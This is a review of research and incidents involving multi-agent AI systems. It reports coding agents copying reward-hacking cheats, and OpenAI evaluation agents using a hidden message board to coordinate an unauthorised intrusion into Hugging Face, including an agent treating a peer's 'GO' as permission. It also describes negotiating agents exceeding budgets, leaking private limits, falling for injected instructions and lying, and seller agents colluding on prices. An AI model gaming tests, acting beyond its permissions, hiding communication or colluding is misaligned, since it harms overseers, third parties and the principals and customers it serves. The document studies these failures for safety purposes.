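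Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with a reviewer agent that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so its rejections show that the model could recognise the cheat as a violation. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing it would stop the copying.

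### A second task and networks of 256 agents

Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The carryover seems to depend mostly on what remains in the agent's context. Similarly, wiping agents' memories ended the unsupported approvals in Cahyono's experiments.

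To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

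The planted cheater cannot have started all of the cheating. In a network with 191 unplanted agents, 11% is about 21 agents, and only six could see the planted cheat. The others may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail it, compared with none when the record was empty. Whether cheating spreads also seems to depend on the task, since all 3,055 submissions on the second problem followed the rule.

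### Early warnings and other remedies

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was shown as accepted. Agents in the second group had to choose between a teammate's objection and the system's acceptance of the cheat.

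Warnings reduced cheating, and repeating them reduced it further. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. A warning placed as a note above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

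Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Models that did not copy, and models that did

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result does not show that Claude models in general resist copying cheats.

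Other evidence points against that conclusion. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave other agents code that these models had written for different tasks. Given ten examples of a cheat that looked like ordinary test software, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Opus 4.7 cheated in only 19% when the examples came from a model whose usual cheat looked unrelated to the task.

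GPT-5.5 also cheated after reading ten examples, in 25% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it saw the error messages. The two studies seem to rank the companies' models in opposite orders, but they didn't test any of the same models as potential copiers. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule and a way to report a broken task. One study's ranking of models by safety may therefore not hold in another setting.

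Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat should spread. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs are cheats, and each new agent reads k passing programs. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after reading one cheat, and u the probability that an agent solves the task honestly after reading none. Then about kxθ of the new attempts are cheats that pass, and about u are honest solutions. The share of cheats in the next round is therefore about x multiplied by

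R = kθ / u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If agents read five programs and θ is 0.1, R is 0.63 when 80% of honest attempts succeed, but 2.5 when only 20% do. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because fewer honest solutions compete with the cheats. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, the share of cheats grew even after the agent that started the cheating had left. Comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

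Cheating can spread to a programmer agent even when it has no code to copy. In other tests by Hu and colleagues, honest programmer agents carried out plans written by a cheating model, including the cheats. Some orchestrators also gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model, because its record of passed tests looked good. A separate verifier agent blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

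The spread of harmful ideas has so far been easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. In teams of six coding agents, a passion for whale welfare spread more easily than the belief that AI should dominate people, which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 agents did not adopt. In another set-up, where agents met in pairs, a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune, and it still worked when the researchers optimised the messages to overcome it. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

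This result does not directly apply to reward hacking, because a speech about whales distracts a coding agent from its task, while a cheat helps it finish. Vaid's agents were instructed from the start not to cheat, and most of them still copied an accepted cheat. Anderson also suspects that researchers have trouble simulating the kinds of ideas that would spread among real agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

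In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and no person directed the attack.

The agents had begun using such a board months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed, according to OpenAI's technical report. Others found such notes and wrote their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the board. Anderson wrote that the company had not detected the board. The technical report shows that some employees had, but that the leaders in charge of the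 response did not know about it or understand its importance.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve secret text as proof. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

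Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the company compared the attack to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that Hugging Face counted five days of activity. OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

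### What drove the agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

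Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret texts without exploiting the programs. But they believed, from reading the paper on ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each text, and they spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

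OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main reason for their behavior was that they were looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents' goal was a passing score.

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time soon joined. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful to everyone. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

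Some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk but could help the others find a way to cheat. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating grew out of training in which agents learned to work in teams. METR did not examine the training, so it has not confirmed this explanation.

OpenAI's account, published the same day as Anderson's, describes agents in the group that refused to take part and some that tried to block the transfer of private data. Anderson had found no evidence that any agent tried to stop the others. Agents also argued over tactics and got in each other's way.

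METR's figures have limits as well. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and agreed the questions with METR. The investigation left out the earlier training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

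The evaluation did not use OpenAI's usual ChatGPT software and instructions. OpenAI later found that these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It is also training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

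### How far the experiments explain the incident

Vaid's experiments make parts of the incident less surprising. In both the experiments and the incident, agents faced tasks with no honest solution, could read what others had tried, and broke limits they had recognised. Hu and colleagues' model also predicts that cheating spreads easily when honest success is this rare. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that copied cheats in Vaid's tests, though a different, unreleased model was responsible for most of the attack.

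During the attack, no software labelled the agents' actions as accepted, and the permission to proceed, a "GO", came from another agent. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, a chat message from the cheater endorsing its own cheat had no effect. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. OpenAI's agents may have been more deferential because of their team training, or a direct order with a deadline may be more persuasive than an endorsement.

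The experiments also cannot explain the scale of the cooperation. Vaid's agents could make at most 20 tool calls and had little to do but solve the problem or cheat. OpenAI's agents ran for days, divided the work and took risks for each other. This was collusion in a fuller sense than copying a teammate's cheat, because the agents cooperated to get better scores at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

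Nobody knows how many of the agents would have attacked without seeing others do it. About 95% of them ran on one model, and identical agents tend to make the same choices. METR found, for example, that two agents had separately invented personal mailboxes on the board. Most of the agents that found the board were looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% that joined may not resemble the tens of thousands of others in the evaluation.

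Similar behaviour has appeared at other companies. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that they can repeat the evaluation with and without a message board and measure how much the agents influenced each other. METR could not do this for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it to researchers.

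## Agents that bargain and trade for people

When a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent, every dollar off the price helps one principal and costs the other, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all working towards a passing score. Either agent can harm its own principal, for example by paying too much, or harm the other side to benefit its principal, for example by lying about a product's condition.

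Companies already offer agents of this kind. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) cites Pine AI, which negotiates bills over the phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Other companies let agents negotiate contracts with their suppliers, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that these companies are still deciding how much authority to give the software.

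### The parts of a negotiating agent

A negotiating agent needs instructions from its principal, a way to make offers and the power to accept one. The instructions say what the principal wants to buy or sell and usually include a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. The agent has to keep this price private, because a seller who learns that the buyer would pay $100 has little reason to accept less.

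In ordinary text, it can be hard to tell an offer from talk. If an agent writes that similar bicycles usually go for $80, it may or may not be offering $80. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* by giving their agents separate tools for sending a message, making a binding offer, answering an offer and leaving without a deal. An agent could write anything to persuade the other side, but only an accepted offer made a sale, so the software could calculate exactly what each side had gained.

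An agent's power to accept a deal without approval is the power that matters most to the person it represents. Requiring approval can waste that person's time, but without it the agent can commit them to a bad deal before anyone notices.

### Protocols for talking and paying

Agents on one company's team can use any message format that its framework supports. Agents from different makers need a shared protocol, a set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets such agents exchange messages directly. Sander and colleagues found that every agent-to-agent protocol in their sample can mix different kinds of content in a message and track a conversation over several turns. Haggling requires both, because an agent sends arguments as well as prices and must build on earlier offers.

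AP2 is a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) explains that AP2 uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to handle payments started by agents. The signatures let a shop or bank check who issued a Mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

Neither protocol makes an agent honest or good at bargaining. A valid signature can show that a buyer authorised a purchase, but not that the price was reasonable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, points out that one attacker can create many identities to manipulate a reputation system. An attacker can also write messages that exploit a model's biases to get better terms.

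### How a sale divides the gain

Suppose a seller will part with a used bicycle for $60 or more, and a buyer will pay up to $100. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. The total gain is the buyer's limit b minus the seller's limit s, here $40, and the price p divides it:

Seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

Buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

At a price of $90, the seller gains $30, or 75% of the $40 total, and the buyer gains $10. A price of $70 would reverse the shares. Changing the price between these two points moves money from one side to the other without changing the total. If the agents fail to agree, the whole $40 is lost.

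If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both sides and the right outcome would be no sale. Neither agent knows the other's limit, so neither can tell whether the other is bluffing or no deal is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under this uncertainty, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both sides pursue their own interests, are free to walk away and receive no subsidy.

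Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, used this set-up to compare five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. That made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile sale was possible for 400 of the products and impossible for the other 200. All the models received the same instructions, including advice on strategy. (Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December that Yale had featured an analysis with the same number of negotiations and models. It is probably this study, which dates from April.)

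The table shows the average share of the gain that each model took when it reached a deal, and the bicycle price that corresponds to that share.

| Model | Share as buyer | Bicycle price | Share as seller | Bicycle price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | $81 | 77.0% | $91 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | $82 | 72.6% | $89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | $86 | 49.6% | $80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | $86 | 57.7% | $83 |
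| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | $90 | 57.6% | $83 |

Sellers usually took more than half, perhaps because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, but as a buyer it conceded the least.

o3 bargained hard but still lost few sales. Where a worthwhile sale was possible, it reached a deal in 98.0% of cases as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller, the highest rate in both roles. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got the smallest share and reached a deal least often, in 86.4% of cases. With only five models, the study cannot show that a high opening price caused o3's success, since o3 may also have judged its opponents better.

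### Project Deal: 69 people and four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used things that people owned and wanted to get rid of, whereas the goods in that tournament existed only as listings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without asking anyone. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.

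Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the Opus-only markets counted, and the participants did not learn which until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants brought in the goods and exchanged them.

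Anthropic estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates may overstate how much better Opus haggled. It assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities. The person with the Opus agent would have benefited either way.

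The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages may have hidden the problem. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, an advantage in buying and an advantage in selling would cancel out.

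Two other measures don't have this problem. People rated their satisfaction with individual deals 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, though 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. People may also have cared more about which things they got than about saving two dollars.

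An agent can also fail its principal by buying the wrong thing. One employee's agent bought the same model of snowboard that he already owned. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents predicted what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agents put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

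Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly.

### Whether bargaining instructions matter

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to negotiate hard. The instruction made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to negotiate hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. They were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less. Project Swap reran its markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

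The International AI Negotiation Competition seems to contradict this. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues had people from over 40 countries write and refine instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The scenarios ranged from a simple sale to contracts with several terms. Principles from research on human negotiation still applied. In particular, MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results against other agents.

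The two studies tested different instructions, so both results may be right. Vaccaro and colleagues' entrants designed whole strategies to win a contest. Project Deal's participants mentioned a preference in a short interview, and Claude later read the transcripts and sorted them into aggressive and not aggressive. Comparing those two groups could easily miss the effect of a carefully written strategy. A finding that aggression doesn't help is also compatible with a finding that warmth does.

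Warmth is also compatible with o3's success in the Yale tournament. An agent can ask for three times its limit in a friendly tone, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse as a buyer because it raised its offers quickly. Since all five models had the same instructions, the differences in their results must come from the models. The tournament does not show whether better instructions could have made up for a weaker model, which would matter to someone with a cheap agent.

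### Agents that break their principal's limits

An agent that ignores its instructions can lose its principal money even when the opponent is no stronger. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real vehicles, electronic devices and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, the agents should never have made a deal, because the seller would have lost money at any price the buyer could afford.

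The agents wrote ordinary text, and GPT-4o read each round to identify the current price and whether the buyer had accepted it. A negotiation could last at most 30 rounds. The table shows how often each model broke its limit, averaged over all budgets.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
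| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so the people who could least afford it were most at risk. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

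Some people with generous budgets also lost money because their agents paid more than the retail price. This typically happened after the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation. Many agents revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided this. More generally, agents with more to spend bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

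In some other negotiations, the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The principal did not overpay, but still paid for the computing and got neither a deal nor a clear refusal.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a weaker agent costs its user. They compared sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with sales in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model took one side. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. A seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The estimates rest on only 39 negotiations that every pair completed, with an average price of more than $1.4 million, so they mostly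 describe house sales.

Newer agents negotiate better. *PieArena* (2026) compared models with people on business-school cases, in 167 sessions at an elite business school, and found that leading agents had reached the level of MBA students. But more skilled agents are not always better at staying within a budget. In Zhu and colleagues' study, o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, yet it overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini.

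The design of the negotiation may affect how often agents break their limits. Bergemann and colleagues also tested o3 and GPT-4.1, and both broke their limits as buyers in fewer than 1% of cases. The instructions in that study required agents to calculate the gain before accepting, and agents accepted through a separate tool. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o had to infer acceptance from a conversation, so some of the violations they counted may be misreadings. The two studies' budgets differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Payment software that refuses any amount above the limit would be safer than either arrangement because it does not rely on the model, but it could not prevent an agent from paying too much within the limit.

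### A market in which agents also have to search

Magentic Marketplace, a simulation that Microsoft released in October 2025, covers the whole process of trading, from finding a business to paying it. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay for a proposal. A service agent answers questions and sends proposals that list items and prices. Each side has to ask for information that only the other has. For instance, the assistant is not told at first which restaurants have outdoor seating, and the restaurants' agents are not told the customer's budget.

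Bansal and colleagues filled the market with invented customers and businesses, in one case 100 customers and 300 Mexican restaurants. They measured a customer's gain as

Gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is then $22. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant produces a gain of $12, while paying $9 at one without music produces a loss of $9. The sum of all customers' gains is their welfare.

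When the software gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash achieved nearly the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to write their own queries and read pages of imperfect results. Even then, the leading models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about features such as live music.

Assistants made worse choices when they had longer lists of search results. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

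Part of the reason may be that assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from offering better food or lower prices.

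How much it harms customers when an assistant accepts the first proposal depends on the later ones. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results matters. If the competing proposals are equally good, taking the first is a sensible way to save time. It harms the customer when a better offer is still on its way, which is more likely when the assistant has contacted many unsuitable businesses. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

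Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the assistants by filling their business descriptions with false awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most attempts, although forceful false instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews, which have long worked on people, also worked on the two small models.

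The simulated agents could not learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant could disappoint one customer without losing the next. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a more lasting market in which people's agents buy from and sell to each other and rate their trading partners. It tests five models under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure and instructions to behave badly. It also follows each failure through the transaction, so it can distinguish a false claim that nobody believed from one that led to a purchase.

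### Failing the principal and wronging the other side

A manipulated assistant harms its own principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) divides such failures into leaking private information that the other side can exploit and letting manipulative messages replace proper evidence. Zhu and colleagues' buyers leaked private information when they revealed their budgets, and the assistants that paid dishonest restaurants accepted manipulative messages in place of evidence. Even an honest answer can be disloyal in this sense, because a buyer's agent that truthfully says it can pay up to $100 helps the seller at its principal's expense.

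Loyalty does not require lying. The agent can decline to state its limit, or simply offer $70. If it says it cannot pay more than $70, it has made a false statement to get a better price. A hard bargain on its own is not a wrong to the other side either, since a buyer who pays $91 for the bicycle still gains $9. (Sellers that agree on prices among themselves are a different matter.)

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, similarly distinguishes transferring value to the other side from destroying it, for instance by delaying or by accepting a deal that leaves one's principal worse off. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 sometimes accepted such deals as a seller. When no worthwhile sale was possible, it still sold below its limit in 11.5% of negotiations with o3. Suppose the bicycle's seller needs at least $60 and the buyer will pay at most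 $50, but they settle on $45. The buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off. The seller's agent has failed its principal, and the buyer has gained from that failure, whether or not the buyer's agent said anything false.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied deliberate deception in *When Agents Lie* (2026) by having agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They tested three leading models in six games of ten rounds each. In these games, members of a group announced what they would do, rather than haggling over a price as buyers and sellers. For example, in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, an agent could privately plan to order an expensive dish, announce a cheap one and then order the expensive one. The private plan let the researchers distinguish this kind of lie from a change of mind after hearing the other agents.

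In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. That percentage is a share of the broken announcements, not of all announcements. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a company cannot assume that a model honest in one kind of deal will be honest in the next. A company that reads its own agent's plans might catch a planned lie before the agent acts, but the other side sees only the announcement.

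Models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as a commitment or as non-binding talk. In mixed groups, this difference produced payoff gaps of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Agents that took announcements at face value could be at a disadvantage even when the other agents were no better at negotiating.

An agent can also mislead without planning to deceive. In Project Deal, one agent was arranging for another employee to spend a day with its principal's dog. An agent in that conversation explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person writing online. The invented excuse did no damage, and the two people and the dog had their day out, but an invented detail about a used car's condition could cost the buyer a lot.

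Training an agent to bargain better may make it less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained agents to get more out of a deal and had a judge with full information check what they said. The agents became stronger bargainers but told the truth less. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the sellers became aggressive and did better, instead of the two sides reaching a fair split. The total gain fell below that of untrained agents. A developer that scores its agent only on price would reward dishonest and aggressive bargaining.

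Bergemann and colleagues found a different problem with rewards. They first trained small Qwen models on examples of good negotiations, which roughly doubled the share of the gain the models took but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the deals but reversed much of the improvement in price. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, and they recommend an explicit penalty for breaking the limit.

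The operator of a marketplace cannot retrain its users' agents, but it can penalize dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes penalties to an agent's reputation. These can work only if the agent or its owner will need that reputation again. An owner who can open a new account after every bad sale loses little, so the identity problem that *SoK* describes matters for honesty as well as security.

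## Seller agents that fix prices

A seller's agent can overcharge customers without lying to them if it and its competitors stop undercutting each other. The sellers usually gain from this.

### Why competing sellers undercut each other

In the Bertrand game, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time and buyers take the cheapest offer. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 per unit, and 100 customers will each pay up to $20. If both sellers charge $20, they split the customers and earn $500 each. If one charges $19.99, it gets all 100 customers and earns $999. The other then has the same reason to charge $19.98, and so on until the price is close to $10. At that point, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

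A cartel that holds the price at $20 earns $1,000 per round, and customers would have kept nearly all of that under competition. Each member could earn more in a single round by undercutting the others, but in a repeated game it should expect retaliation. If the others respond by cutting their prices to $10 for good, the seller that undercut them earns $999 once and nothing afterwards. In a cartel of two, each member earns more than that in two rounds by keeping to $20. In a cartel of eight, each member earns only $125 per round and needs eight rounds to earn more than $999, so larger cartels are harder to hold together. Sellers can retaliate without exchanging messages, because they only need to see each other's prices.

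### With and without a private channel

In 2026, Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, where sellers compete on price. All had the same wholesale price of 10, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

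When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public price list. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but identical prices alone do not show it, because sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete, though that price would be close to 10. Anthropic did not publish the prices, the models or the number of runs, so its account is stronger evidence of explicit collusion than of tacit collusion.

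Similarity between agents does not always help them cooperate, either. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

### How wording changes prices

Earlier experiments give better evidence of high prices without communication. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The products differed slightly, so a seller that charged a little more kept some of its customers, which puts the competitive price above cost. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

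Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Nobody told the agents to collude or that their competitor was a program. The instructions came in two versions, both of which told the agent to seek the highest long-run profit. The profit wording added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, while the undercutting wording added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

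Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit wording led to even higher prices, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. All 20 times the researchers asked, agents with the profit wording also confirmed that lower prices sell more. The wording therefore seems to have changed the agents' focus rather than their information about how prices affect sales.

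The agents' plans suggest that they aimed to avoid price wars. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while a plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The changes were small, but they show that the plans influenced prices.

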